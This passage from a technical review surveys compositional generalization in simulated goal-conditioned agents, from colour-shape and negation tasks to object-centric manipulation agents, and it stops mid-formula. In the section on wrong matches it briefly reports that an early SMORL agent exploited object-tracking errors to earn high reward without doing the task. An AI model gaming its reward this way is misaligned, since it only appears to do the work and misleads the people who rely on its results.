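Between 2019 and 2025, several groups trained agents from random weights entirely inside a simulator and tested them on held-out combinations of attributes. Because the experimenter writes every instruction, the agent has never had to carry out a combination that is missing from the training list. The experimenter can also change one factor, such as the camera's position or the number of trained objects, while keeping the others fixed.

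### Colours, shapes and verbs

The agent in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) has no components designed specifically for composition. A convolutional network processes the image, a recurrent network reads the instruction word by word, and a second recurrent network combines their outputs over time and chooses the actions.

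In their colour-shape task, the agent faces two objects and must go to the one that fits an instruction such as "find a red ball". They used ten colours and ten shapes, and held out 4 of the 100 combinations for the test by never pairing red or green with the hat or the ice lolly in a training instruction. On these combinations, five agents trained in a 3D room averaged 0.97, and five trained in a flat grid world seen from above averaged 0.91. With so few agents, the difference was not statistically significant. The wrong object sometimes shared the target's colour and sometimes its shape. If the two cases were equally common, an agent that used only one of the words would score about 0.75, so these agents were mostly using both. The agents had also trained on 96% of the colour-shape combinations, well above the 75% or so at which the image classifiers of Uselis and colleagues became reliable.

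A second task combined verbs with objects, with much less training coverage. The agent practised lifting ten objects and putting three of them on a bed, and was then tested on putting the other seven there. An additive rule would determine the answer, since all ten objects appear with the lifting verb and three of them also appear with the putting verb. Agents in both worlds scored 0.99 in training, but on the held-out instructions they scored 0.63 in the 3D room and 0.40 in the grid world. When grid-world agents failed, some put the wrong object on the bed and others ran out of time. In a larger version of the 3D task, with about twenty objects in the putting instructions, the agent succeeded on over 90% of held-out instructions.

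To explain the gap between the two worlds, Hill and colleagues replaced the grid-world agent's fixed view of the whole 9 × 9 room with a 5 × 5 window centred on the agent. Training accuracy fell to 0.93, but accuracy on held-out instructions rose from 0.40 to 0.60. Because the small window also hid part of the room, which might have forced the agent to remember more, they then tried a centred window large enough to show everything, and those agents scored 0.64. Their explanation is that the agent always appears at the same place in its own image, so walking to a bed two squares to the left looks much the same anywhere in the room, and the network can reuse what it has learned.

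The other part of their explanation is the variety of views the agent gets. They gave the colour-shape task to a nearly identical network that saw only the first frame and answered "left" or "right". It scored 0.80 on held-out combinations, while an agent that could move scored 1.00. An agent that walks up to a red ball sees it from many distances and angles, which works like extra training images. The classifier also did slightly worse in training (0.95 against 1.00), perhaps because it saw the objects only from afar, so generalization may not account for the whole gap.

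### Negation

The same study contains the clearest early case of an agent generalizing to a systematically wrong goal. The room again holds two objects. The agent earns a reward for going to the box when told to "find a box" and for going to the other object when told to "find not a box". Agents were trained on the positive instruction for every object but on the negated one for only some of them. They were then tested on negated instructions for eight other objects, where guessing would score 0.50.

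| Objects with trained negations | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

When an agent trained on six negations was told to find something that was not a racket, it was more likely to go to the racket than to the other object. It substituted "find a racket", a familiar instruction with the same noun, for the one it was given.

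Hill and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned "not a book" as a list of the other five trained objects. Such a list gives no guidance about rackets, which would explain a score near chance but not one below it. Additivity offers a possible reason for the rest. Suppose the room holds a racket and a book, and let f be the score for walking to the racket. Correct behaviour requires

f(find, racket) = 1,  f(find, book) = 0

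f(find not, racket) = 0,  f(find not, book) = 1

The two diagonals sum to 2 and 0, so negation, like the colour-matching rule, is not additive. A model that can only add would learn from the positive instructions to move towards rackets when given the word "racket". It would still tend to walk to the racket when "not" was added, because "not" could not reverse the effect of that word alone.

The agents with 100 trained negations did better than this account allows, so they had learned more than a sum. They could do so because training changed their internal features, as it did in the small networks that Lippl and Stachenfeld used to solve the equivalence task. The number of words may not be the only cause of their better performance, because the largest training set included a pillow and toilet tissue, which probably look much like the held-out cushion and toilet roll.

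### Why one code per instruction cannot generalize

An agent also needs its goals encoded in a way that reflects what instructions have in common. *ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) compared three encodings in 3D rooms built on the game Doom, with instructions such as "Go to the green torch". When the agent reached an object, an automatic teacher described it in words. The agent then also trained on the attempt as if that description had been the instruction, so many failed attempts became useful examples.

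The first code was one-hot, which represents instruction i as a list of zeros with a single 1 in position i. The second came from a recurrent network that processed the words in order and was trained along with the agent. The third came from InferLite, a sentence encoder that was pretrained on text and kept fixed while the agent trained.

Agents with each of the three codes succeeded 80% of the time on single instructions from the training set. Their results differed on harder instructions that joined two targets with "and". On trained instructions of this kind, agents succeeded 97% of the time with the recurrent network, 88% with InferLite and 24% with one-hot codes. On held-out ones, they succeeded 83% of the time with the recurrent network and 62% with InferLite. These are averages over only two training runs per code.

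One-hot codes can't support generalization to a held-out instruction even in principle. The network's first step multiplies the code eᵢ by a matrix W of learned numbers, and the single 1 picks out one column:

z = W eᵢ = wᵢ

Training on instruction i changes only column wᵢ. If instruction j never occurs in training, wⱼ keeps its random starting values, and the policy receives a vector that carries no information about the request. Even after training on 99 of 100 combinations, the network has no information that the hundredth shares a colour with some of them. Lippl and Stachenfeld's similarities κ₁ and κ₀ are equal and the salience S is zero, so the entire representation is specific to individual combinations.

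The same property explains the 24% on trained instructions, because the agent has to learn each joined instruction separately. Chan and colleagues also compared the learned vectors for single instructions. Those from the two language encoders clustered by object, colour and size, while the one-hot vectors were almost uncorrelated.

Using a separate one-hot code for each attribute avoids this problem, because "red cube" and "red ball" then share the code for red. This is what the theory calls a perfectly disentangled goal, and it makes generalization possible but does not guarantee it.

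### Building the structure into the network

Spilsbury and Ilin (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning via Induced Model Sparsity*, found a very large generalization failure despite disentangled inputs. Their grid-world agent receives an instruction such as "go to the red ball", and the type and colour of the object in each cell as separate numbers. Of the 18 combinations of three types and six colours, they held out six, one for each colour.

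They divided the agent into a goal-identification module, which marks the cell to reach, and a planner, which finds the way there. The module gives cell (j, k) the score

S_jk = Πₐ σ(α Σ_w c_jk,a · g_w + β)

Here a ranges over the attributes of the cell and w over the words of the instruction. The vectors c and g for attributes and words are learned, as are the numbers α and β, and σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. The sum measures how well the words match one attribute, such as the cell's colour. Multiplying the scores for all the attributes acts as an "and", so a red box scores low for "red ball" even though its colour is right. During training, a penalty pushes every match between a word and an attribute towards zero unless the data support it. Without the penalty, for example, the module partly associated "box" with the colour blue.

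The following scores measure how well the marked cells match the true goal cells, where 1 is a perfect match. They are not task success rates.

| Goal-identification network | Trained combinations | Held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|
| FiLM (the instruction rescales image features) | 0.983 | 0.015 |
| Transformer | 1.000 | 0.799 |
| Penalty only, attributes merged | 0.974 | 0.069 |
| Separate attributes only, no penalty | 0.891 | 0.739 |
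| Separate attributes and penalty | 0.951 | 0.951 |

FiLM's near-perfect score on trained combinations is no guide to its performance on held-out ones. The penalty also helped little when the module merged an object's attributes into one vector before comparing them with the words. With both parts in place, the agent scored as high on held-out combinations as on trained ones. With 50 demonstrations per goal, the complete agent about matched the baselines' best performance on trained goals, which they typically needed 2,500 demonstrations per goal to reach.

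This works because the designers knew which attributes exist and how they combine, a strong assumption that Wiedemer and colleagues also needed for their theorem. The module and planner also can't handle compound goals, such as visiting two objects.

Logeswaran, Carvalho and Lee (2023), in *Learning Compositional Tasks from Language Instructions*, put the structure at the other end of the network, where it chooses actions. Their agent works in a simulated kitchen and follows sentences written by people, such as "Pick the knife and slice the bread." It estimates a value Q for each interaction, which consists of a verb b and an object o. They compared two forms of this estimate:

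Q_full = f(b, o | image, text, attended object)

Q_add = f₁(b | image, text, attended object) + f₂(o | text)

The first held-out split contained new pairs of objects. For example, an agent trained to put a potato in a pan and an apple on a plate had to put a potato on a plate. The second split used an object in a kind of task where it had never appeared in training, such as slicing lettuce when the agent had only learned to pick it up. Each split had five task types.

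| Agent | Trained tasks, new wording | New object pairs | New task-object pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent instruction encoder | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Gated attention | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Attention with Q_full | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Attention with Q_add | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The last two agents differ only in how they compute Q, and they perform almost equally well on trained tasks but very differently on held-out ones. Part of the reason is that Q_full treats "slice lettuce" as a separate action, which no training task required, so the agent had no chance to learn when that action is useful. One-hot instructions cause a similar problem.

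That can't be the whole explanation, because putting a potato on a plate requires only interactions that occurred in training, and the first split was still hard for the agent with Q_full. In Q_add, the object score f₂ also depends on the text alone, so the camera image can't affect how it ranks objects. Some of the improvement may therefore come from preventing the agent from using the scene as a shortcut, rather than from addition. Logeswaran and colleagues did not test the two changes separately. They also made the task easier by giving the agent a perfect object recogniser, keeping it in one kitchen, and rewarding it after each correct interaction, which also let it track how many steps it had completed.

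### Teaching single concepts first

In *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement*, Lin, Azaman and colleagues (2023) kept the network the same and changed the order of training. They used five colours and five shapes in a 3D room with four objects. They held out 5 of the 25 colour-shape pairs, with each colour and each shape appearing in exactly one held-out pair. The agent received each instruction as one code for the colour and another for the shape.

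Agents trained on pairs from the start reached an average reward of 9 out of 10 on the trained pairs after about 67,000 episodes and on the held-out pairs after about 95,000. For about 27,000 episodes, they followed their training instructions well but did not yet generalize reliably. Rydel measured similar delays in networks whose training data already determined the answer.

Other agents first spent 168,000 episodes learning from single words, going to any red object for "red" and to any cube for "cube". They then needed only about 600 episodes to master the trained pairs and 5,500 for the held-out ones, which the paper presents as a twentyfold speed-up on the held-out pairs. Counting both stages, these agents needed almost twice as much training as the ones that started with pairs.

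A harder test gives better evidence for the single-word stage. Its instructions named one colour and two shapes, and no agent had trained on instructions of that form. Agents trained in both stages earned an average reward of about 5.5, whether or not the combinations overlapped with their training pairs. Agents trained for the same total number of episodes on pairs alone earned −8.3 on combinations that overlapped and −23.2 on those that did not. Agents whose pairs-only training stopped at 67,000 episodes did better, earning 2.8 and −5.1. Extra practice on the same twenty pairs thus made the agents worse at recombining them, and single-word training avoided this.

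Lin, Kumar and Tan (2025), in *Human-Like Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Synthetic Environments*, extended the approach to determiners ("few yellow cubes", "those green cylinders") and prepositions ("green capsule on red cube"). They held out some pairings of a determiner or preposition with a shape, which removed between a fifth and a quarter of the instructions (the paper's text and split tables give different proportions). The agent chose among four targets. One wrong target had the right colour and shape but usually the wrong determiner or preposition, so an agent that ignored that word would succeed about half the time.

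The researchers stopped training once an agent succeeded on 80% of its training instructions. For determiners, agents trained on all eight words at once then succeeded on 77.5% of held-out instructions, while those that started with two or four words scored 76% and 79%, respectively. Starting with fewer words made learning slightly faster but hardly changed generalization. It mattered much more for prepositions. Agents trained on all eight prepositions at once had not learned the training instructions after 3.5 million episodes, and they scored 24.8% on held-out ones, which is chance level. Those that started with two or four prepositions reached 80% on the training instructions after 2.2 and 2.9 million episodes, respectively, and then scored about 76% on held-out ones.

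In these experiments, agents that learned the training instructions also generalized, and the curriculum mattered when agents didn't learn those instructions without it. An agent can therefore do poorly on held-out combinations because it never mastered the trained ones, so studies need to report scores on both. In a final test that combined determiners and prepositions in one instruction, the agent succeeded 53% of the time. It did so only after another 100,000 episodes on instructions of that form, so this result doesn't measure generalization without practice.

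### Harder splits for the same network

A network that handles one kind of held-out combination may fail on another. The 2020 dataset gSCAN moved the commands of SCAN into a grid world, where a network reads a command such as "walk to the red square cautiously" and outputs the full list of actions. One of its splits withholds the phrase "yellow square" from training. Wu, Kreiss and colleagues found in *ReaSCAN* that a network needed both words in only 62.7% of these tests. In another 25.2%, the colour alone was enough to find the target because the scene contained no other yellow object.

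Their own dataset, published in 2021, adds objects that a network would choose if it misread part of the command. It also adds relative clauses, as in a square "that is in the same row as" a blue circle. They tested a graph network that had been the best published model on gSCAN, and counted an answer as correct only if every action matched:

| Test | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| New examples of trained kinds | 98.96% |
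| Unseen phrase "yellow square" | 92.25% |
| Red squares, never a target in training | 42.05% |
| Two relations that never occurred together | 52.80% |
| A relative clause inside another | 22.07% |

The second and third tests both combine a familiar colour with a familiar shape, but their scores differ by 50 points. Red squares appeared in the background of about 266,000 training examples but were never the target or part of the command. The network may have learned that red squares don't matter. Misleading correlations of this kind produced scores below chance in Lippl and Stachenfeld's experiments. Nested clauses are a different problem, closer to productivity, because the command has a structure that was absent from training.

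### Adding a pretrained text encoder

Some of these studies replaced one part of the agent with a pretrained one. In the 2023 task with colours and shapes, Lin and colleagues replaced the separate attribute codes with frozen text encoders. Agents using CLIP reached the required reward on held-out pairs after about 73,000 episodes, compared with 95,000 for the attribute codes. Agents using BERT, which unlike CLIP was trained on text alone, had not reached it after 200,000 episodes, although their average reward of 8.5 was close. The researchers suggest that BERT's codes separate colours from shapes poorly because its training never connected words with images.

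The CLIP agents also earned an average reward of 6.9 on five colours they had never trained on. When Chan and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, such as "red" with "crimson", the agent with InferLite still succeeded on 66% of its trained instructions. Both tests used new words, but on new combinations, the recurrent network that learned from scratch did better than InferLite.

In all these agents, the vision and the policy still started from random weights. A vision-language-action model starts with knowledge of both images and words, and was probably trained on phrases like "blue cube" many times before its first robot demonstration. A combination missing from the demonstrations can therefore have appeared in pretraining, and an experimenter can't list everything the model has learned. Such a model might generalize from demonstrations that cover a much smaller share of the attribute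 pairs than the two thirds or more that most of these agents trained on. Or a narrow set of demonstrations might teach it a shortcut that overrides its earlier knowledge. Experiments with agents trained from scratch can't show which of these happens, because those agents have no earlier knowledge to draw on or override.

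## Agents whose goals are sets of objects

When the goal is a photograph of the finished table, an object-centric encoder can turn it into a factored goal such as {blue cube at p₁, red cube at p₂}. Each vector records what an object looks like and where it is, and the policy has to move each object to the position in its vector.

Representing a goal as a set of objects changes which combinations count as new. The sentence "blue cube on green plate" pairs two colours, but a photograph of the result shows a blue cube at certain coordinates. If the agent pushed blue cubes all over the table in training, this goal is familiar, whichever plate lies there. The agent still has to match each object in front of it to the vector that represents it in the goal, and keep the objects from getting in each other's way.

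### One object at a time

*Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2020) introduces SMORL, an agent that pursues a goal for one object at a time. Its encoder learns from recordings of a robot arm moving at random and describes each object by an appearance vector and a location vector.

SMORL gets no goals from outside during training. It takes the appearance of an object currently on the table and attaches a location sampled from those in the recordings. The policy then computes

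A = softmax(z_g W_q (Z W_k)ᵀ / √d) Z W_v

where z_g is the goal vector, the rows of Z are the objects in view, the W's are learned matrices and d is the length of the vectors being compared. The softmax turns the similarity between the goal and each object into weights that add up to 1. If the goal concerns the blue cube, that cube should get most of the weight, and A then mostly describes it. A second network turns A and z_g into a movement.

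At test time, SMORL splits a photograph of the desired arrangement into single-object goals and cycles through them until it has achieved them all. When Zadaianchuk and colleagues supplied the true coordinates of three or four pucks, SMORL made progress, but a standard agent that read all the coordinates as one list failed to rearrange any of the pucks.

Part of SMORL's advantage is that it can practise every goal that concerns a single puck. With ten possible places for each of four pucks, there are only 40 such goals, compared with 10⁴ = 10,000 full arrangements. SMORL samples the appearance and the location separately, so no pairing of object and place is systematically missing from its training.

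### When one object disturbs another

A limitation of this approach is that it assumes the single-object goals are independent. If two goal positions are side by side, the arm may knock the first puck away while placing the second.

Zadaianchuk, Martius and Yang (2021), in *Self-supervised Reinforcement Learning with Independently Controllable Subgoals*, addressed this with an agent called SRICS. It first learns to predict how objects move, and derives from this a graph of which objects affect which. For each object i, the graph gives a set Pᵢ of things the agent may need to use to move it, such as the arm. The reward then includes a "selectivity" term, which until object i reaches its goal is

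selᵢ = (movement of i) / (total movement of all objects outside Pᵢ)

The total includes object i itself. If the blue puck moves 3 cm and the arm bumps the red one by 1 cm, selectivity is 3/4. Selectivity reaches 1 only if nothing else moves. SRICS also uses the graph to order its goals. The arm has its own goal position, which SRICS leaves until last because pushing a puck afterwards would move the arm away from it.

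SRICS is one of the few agents of this kind that have been tested on unseen combinations of objects. Four pucks can form four groups of three. The researchers trained SRICS on three of these groups and tested it on the fourth. They could not distinguish its performance on the new group from its performance on the ordinary three-object task.

However, the test was fairly easy. If the training groups are ABC, ABD and ACD, then every pair in the held-out group BCD has already appeared together in training, and the agent has practised moving each of the three objects. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's terms, only the full triple is new, and a sum of terms for pairs would be enough to handle it. SRICS also received the true position and an identity code for each puck, so it never had to recognise one in an image.

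### Every object consults the whole goal

In *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024) used an agent that considers all the objects at once rather than one at a time. The agent sees a table of coloured cubes through two cameras, along with two photographs of the goal.

An encoder called Deep Latent Particles turns each image into 24 "particles" of ten numbers each: two for position, two for size, one each for depth and transparency, and four for appearance. The researchers trained it beforehand on 600,000 images collected while an arm moved at random. The particles come in no fixed order, so the red cube may be the seventh particle in one image and the twelfth in the next.

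The policy starts with self-attention among the particles of the current scene. Each particle adds in a weighted average of information from the others, which lets it take account of nearby cubes and of the same cube in the other camera. Then comes cross-attention to the goal. Scene particle pᵢ collects

zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ v(uⱼ),  αᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( q(pᵢ) · k(uⱼ) / √d )

from the goal particles uⱼ, where q, k and v are learned. Both kinds of particle include appearance, so the red cube's particle can put most of its weight on the red cube in the goal and read its target position from there. In SMORL a single goal searches among the objects, whereas here every object searches among all the goals.

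After another round of self-attention, a learned query pools the particles, regardless of their number or order, into one vector, which a small network converts into a gripper displacement. A second network with the same layout estimates Q(s, a, g), the expected return after action a, and treats the action as an additional particle.

This design does not specify which goal particle belongs to which cube, so the policy learns the matching from the reward. In the main experiments, the researchers computed the reward from the cubes' true positions in the simulator. When they computed it from the particles instead, success with three cubes fell from 0.919 to 0.580, which they attribute to noisy particles and to cubes blocking one another from view. An agent that encoded each image as a single vector never learned to handle even two cubes.

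To see where independence breaks, they trained agents on three cubes with random goal positions and then tested them on goals where all three cubes touch. Success requires every cube to be in place:

| Agent | Input | Random goals | Adjacent goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-Centric RL | true positions | 0.978 | 0.963 |
| SMORL | true positions | 0.932 | 0.716 |
| Entity-Centric RL | images | 0.919 | 0.710 |

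SMORL still placed 86% of the individual cubes correctly when the goals were adjacent, which is consistent with an agent that can move any cube but disturbs the cubes next to it. Considering all the cubes together almost removes this problem when the agent is given their true positions, but not when it is given images. With images, the third agent lost 21 percentage points, about as many as SMORL, perhaps because crowded cubes are harder to see and need more precise placement.

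In a second task, the order of moves matters. The arm must put two cubes into a corridor one cube wide, and the goal specifies whether the red or the green cube goes at the back. The arm can't pull a cube out again, so an agent that picks the order at random starts with the wrong cube half the time and can't recover. Entity-Centric RL did much better than SMORL on this task, even when working from images while SMORL had the true positions.

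### What the generalization theorem covers

Haramati and colleagues also prove a theorem about tables with more objects than in training. They assume that the best possible Q-function for N objects has the form

Q*(s₁, …, s_N, a) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ Σⱼ α*(sᵢ, sⱼ, a) v*(sⱼ, a) / Σⱼ α*(sᵢ, sⱼ, a) ]

Each object contributes a weighted average of single-object scores v*, with positive weights α* that depend on pairs of objects. This resembles one layer of attention. The form suits tasks where the agent repeats much the same procedure for each object, but the researchers assume it rather than derive it for their pushing tasks.

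Suppose the learned Q has the same form, is within ε of Q* for every number of objects from 1 to M, and has normalised weights within δ of the true ones. Then for M + k objects the error is at most

3ε + (3(M + k) + 2) δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With M = 3, k = 2, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the second term is 17 × 0.001 / 0.01 = 1.7. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible return is 1 / (1 − γ) = 100, and the bound allows an error of 1.7% of that plus 3ε. (One coefficient in the printed proof omits an object's attention to itself. Restoring it turns the 17 into 20 and the 1.7 into 2.0.)

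An agent chooses actions by comparing their values, and an error of 1.7 can exceed the differences between them. A movement that leaves the table unchanged only delays what follows, which lowers the return by at most (1 − γ) × 100 = 1. A Q-function can therefore satisfy the bound and still rate such a movement above a useful push. The bound also weakens quickly as the weights get worse, and at δ = 0.06 it exceeds the largest possible return and so guarantees nothing.

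The theorem also allows at most k = M − 1 added objects, so training on three cubes covers at most five. This limit comes from the proof in the appendix, which splits the objects into two groups that are each no larger than the training set allows. With five objects, for example, the proof handles object 1 by using the groups {1, 2, 3} and {1, 4, 5}. In general, the second group contains object i and the k added objects, so k + 1 can't exceed M. A second version of the theorem drops the separate assumption about the weights but keeps this limit, although the appendix's definition of compositional generalization requires a bound for any number of added objects. Neither version covers the experiments with six and twelve cubes.

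### More cubes than in training

An agent trained on three cubes, in colours drawn from six, then had to arrange between one and six. Qi, Haramati and colleagues (2024), in *EC-Diffuser*, later ran the same kind of test on an agent that learns from demonstrations:

| Cubes on the table | 1 | 2 | 3 (trained) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-Centric RL, all cubes in place | 0.973 | 0.963 | 0.838 | 0.723 | 0.570 | 0.398 |
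| Entity-Centric RL, share of cubes in place | 0.973 | 0.981 | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.876 | 0.826 |
| EC-Diffuser, all cubes in place | 0.993 | 0.968 | 0.833 | 0.625 | 0.448 | 0.240 |
| EC-Diffuser, share of cubes in place | 0.993 | 0.981 | 0.886 | 0.858 | 0.767 | 0.711 |

The first row falls steeply largely because it requires every cube to be in place at once. If each of six cubes independently had a 0.826 chance of ending up in place, all six would be in place 32% of the time, and the agent achieved 40%. The share of cubes in place better measures how well the skill carries over, and it fell by only 12 percentage points between three cubes and six. The average return also fell roughly linearly, as the theorem would suggest, but so few points are weak evidence for it.

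This generalization depended on the training as well as the architecture. Haramati and colleagues trained the same network on one, two or three cubes and measured how far the worst-placed cube ended up from its goal. With four cubes on the table, the average distance was 0.051 after training on three, 0.149 after training on two and 0.311 after training on one. The agent trained on one cube failed even with two. Its goal representation was just as factored, but its training had never required it to tell cubes apart or steer around them. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers no additional objects when M = 1.

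In another demonstration, the goal photograph showed three cubes of different colours, but the table in front of the agent held twelve, four of each colour. The agent gathered the cubes of each colour around the position of the matching cube in the photograph. The paper shows this in pictures and gives no success rate.

The way an agent learns matters too. Qi and colleagues trained the attention network from Entity-Centric RL by behaviour cloning, in which the agent learns to predict the actions in recorded demonstrations. In the generalization test, it put only 8% of cubes in place even with the three cubes it had trained on. Three cubes can be moved in six orders, and the demonstrations varied in which cube came first. The network outputs a single action for each situation, so it can't represent several good choices.

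EC-Diffuser avoids this with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, so it can produce one of several good answers. It generates future particles together with the actions, and executes only the first action before planning again. In a separate comparison on three cubes, success was 0.894 when the model generated both particles and actions, and 0.529 when it generated only actions.

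### What was new in each test

These studies all use the word "compositional" or speak of new combinations, but they withheld different things:

| Agent | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| SMORL | two objects | one object |
| SRICS | three of the four possible triples | the fourth triple |
| Entity-Centric RL | three cubes | one to six cubes, or twelve to sort |
| Entity-Centric RL | red, green and blue cubes | new colours, shapes and masses |
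| EC-Diffuser | three cubes | one to six cubes |
| EC-Diffuser | three T-shaped blocks, each with its own goal | three or four blocks, some sharing a goal |

Most of the tests change the number of objects, and one introduces colours not seen in training. None combines familiar attributes in an unseen pairing, as "blue cube on green plate" does after diagonal training. In the cube tasks, start and goal positions are random for every colour, so training includes each colour in every part of the table.

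A test of held-out pairings would be easy to build. During training, the red cube's goal could always lie on the right half of the table while the other cubes had goals on both halves. The test would then put the red cube's goal on the left. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) notes a broader gap in this literature: the performance of such methods on unseen combinations of objects "remains relatively understudied". The closest design is in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026), which reserves 20% of object-property combinations for testing, but its models answer questions about images and are not agents.

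The task with T-shaped blocks comes closest to testing new arrangements of goals. The robot has to rotate each block to the orientation shown in a photograph. In training, three blocks had three colours and three target orientations. In some tests, blocks of the same colour shared a target. With three blocks and one or two distinct targets, EC-Diffuser's average error was about 0.78 radians, compared with 0.82 on the trained arrangement. With four blocks, it was between 0.92 and 0.95. Random behaviour would give 1.57. The error therefore rose little, if at all, on the new arrangements, but 0.82 radians is 47 degrees, so the agent had only partly learned the original task.

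### When an object gets the wrong goal

A policy that matches objects to goals by appearance can fail by carrying the red cube to the blue cube's place. This is the nearest thing to a substitution in these tasks, because the arm would still carry out each movement competently. The standard scores, the share of cubes in place and the distance measures, don't distinguish a red cube on the blue cube's goal from one that the arm never touched.

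Tests with new colours give indirect evidence about compositional generalization. Haramati and colleagues trained a policy on red, green and blue cubes, and it succeeded 91.9% of the time with those colours. Success fell to 37.9% with colours that were in the encoder's training data but not the policy's. Yet it was higher, at 55.0%, with colours that were new to both.

They explain this using the encoder's reconstructions, which replace unfamiliar colours with the nearest familiar ones: brown becomes green, orange becomes yellow, and pink becomes purple. Two different cubes can then receive the same colour, so the policy cannot match each cube to its goal. Shading can also give a cube one colour in the scene and another in the goal photograph. If this is right, success depends more on which colours appear together than on whether each is familiar. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers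 did not count how often cubes went to each other's goals.

Another failure occurred when Slot Attention, a different object-centric encoder, replaced the particle encoder. Slot Attention often encoded two cubes in one vector. The agent then pushed both cubes to the midpoint between their goals and almost never succeeded. The midpoint is a sensible compromise if the agent can infer only one location for the pair. Qi and colleagues saw a milder version of this failure with EC-Diffuser, whose success on two cubes was 0.364 with Slot Attention and 0.917 with particles, though the two encoders were nearly equal on one cube.

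Wrong matches can also corrupt training. An early version of SMORL computed its reward by tracking objects through the video. Zadaianchuk and colleagues noticed that the agent learned to exploit tracking errors to earn a high reward without moving the objects as intended, so they switched to comparing appearances. With a factored goal, objects must therefore be matched correctly in the policy and, if the reward comes from images, in the reward as well.

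Qi and colleagues found that particles representing the same object at different moments attend to each other more strongly in their model than random pairs do (p ≈ 0.000008). This shows that the model keeps track of objects over time, but the comparison doesn't test whether it links each cube to the right goal.

### Subgoals that move only a few objects

SMORL handled one object at a time, which made learning easier but failed when objects interacted. In *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion*, Haramati, Qi and colleagues (2026) recover some of that simplicity without this restriction by giving an existing agent intermediate goals generated by a diffusion model.

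The diffusion model learns from recorded attempts. Given a state s and a later state g from the same recording, it learns to generate the state K steps after s, or g if g comes sooner. When the agent is running, the model proposes several subgoals. The method discards those that are too far away according to the agent's value function V, then picks the remaining subgoal closest to the final goal, meaning the one with the highest V(subgoal, goal). If that subgoal is no closer to the final goal than the current state is, the agent pursues the final goal directly. The procedure repeats after a fixed number of steps.

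A useful subgoal leaves most objects where they are. If three cubes need to move, some recorded attempts begin with the red one and others with the blue one. Averaging over these attempts would produce a subgoal in which every cube moves a little, while a diffusion model can generate one in which only a single cube moves. The attention layers can also copy an object's current vector unchanged into the subgoal. The researchers found that this sparsity emerged from the data and the architecture, without a rule requiring it.

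On the hardest task in the paper's suite, the method raised the underlying agent's success rate to more than two and a half times its original value. The paper also reports generalization to longer tasks and more objects. The gain in success rate comes from breaking up long tasks, and is again little evidence of generalization to attribute pairings absent from the data.

### Positions relative to an object

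The particles in Entity-Centric RL record positions in the camera image. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the many object-centric agents that use such absolute coordinates, and propose a change. Their method chooses an "anchor", usually the object the agent controls, and describes every other object by

Δpᵢ = R (pᵢ − p_anchor)

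where R rotates the scene to match the direction the anchor faces. In the Atari games, objects have no meaningful direction and only the subtraction remains. Velocities get the same treatment. If the whole scene shifts, the input stays exactly the same, so what the agent learns in one place applies everywhere.

Across 13 Atari games, this change raised a transformer agent's score from 0.54 to 1.10, where 1 is human performance, and an ordinary network's from 0.62 to 0.77. When the researchers shifted the picture after training, the transformer with absolute coordinates lost half its score, compared with about 1% for the one with relative coordinates. When the two played each other at table football, the one with absolute coordinates scored 73 of the 50,000 goals.

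The choice of anchor strongly affects performance. In a game of tag with five distracting objects, the agent caught its target 22.4 times per episode with itself as the anchor and 20.7 times with the target as the anchor. With a fixed landmark as the anchor, it caught the target only 1.4 times, close to the 1.8 with absolute coordinates, and with a distractor, 0.7 times. The gain comes from having the relation that determines the next move directly in the input, not from insensitivity to shifts of the whole scene, which the landmark version shares. The agent anchored on itself also caught its target as often with ten distractors as with the five it had trained on.

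This fits the benefit that Hill and colleagues found from centring the grid-world view on the agent, and the same reasoning may apply to goal positions. Suppose the red cube's goals always lay on the right half of the table in training. In absolute coordinates, a goal on the left is a new combination of colour and place. If the policy instead represents each goal as a displacement from its cube, "10 cm further left" is the same input on both halves, so the combination is no longer new. This would fail where absolute position matters, for instance near the edge of the table, and the policy would still have to match the cube to its goal before subtracting their positions. Derstroff and colleagues' results do not test this prediction, because they trained each agent for a single fixed task, without a goal input.

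## Learned goal codes tested on new goals

Many goal-conditioned agents compress the whole goal image or state into one vector, or code, of roughly ten to a few hundred numbers, instead of using a separate vector for each object. Designers often train the goal encoder as part of an autoencoder, in which a decoder reconstructs the image from the code. Such a code keeps the information that distinguishes the training images from one another, but it may omit information needed to distinguish goals requested later.

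An interpolation error occurs when the code of a held-out goal lands between the codes of trained goals and the policy acts as it would for one of these neighbours. The following case is only an illustration. Objects A and B can each stand on the left (−1) or the right (+1), and training contains just two goals, "A left, B right" and "A right, B left". One number is enough to tell them apart, and a linear autoencoder with a one-number code would learn

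z = (x_A − x_B) / 2,  decoded as (x_A, x_B) = (z, −z)

The trained goals get the codes −1 and +1. The average of these codes, 0, decodes to both objects at the same point in the middle, which is not a valid arrangement. Both held-out goals, "both left" and "both right", also have the code 0, so no policy that reads this code can tell them apart. If A should go to −1 and B to −0.8, the code is −0.1, and a policy that treats this as the nearest trained code, −1, moves B all the way to the right.

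A two-number code (x_A, x_B) would preserve all the information about the goal, but the agent could still make the same mistake. In both training goals x_B = −x_A, so a policy that always moves B to −x_A completes both but sends B to the right when someone asks for "both left".

### Disentangled codes

A variational autoencoder (VAE) maps each image x to a small cloud of codes, q(z | x), instead of a single point. Training maximises

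E[log p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

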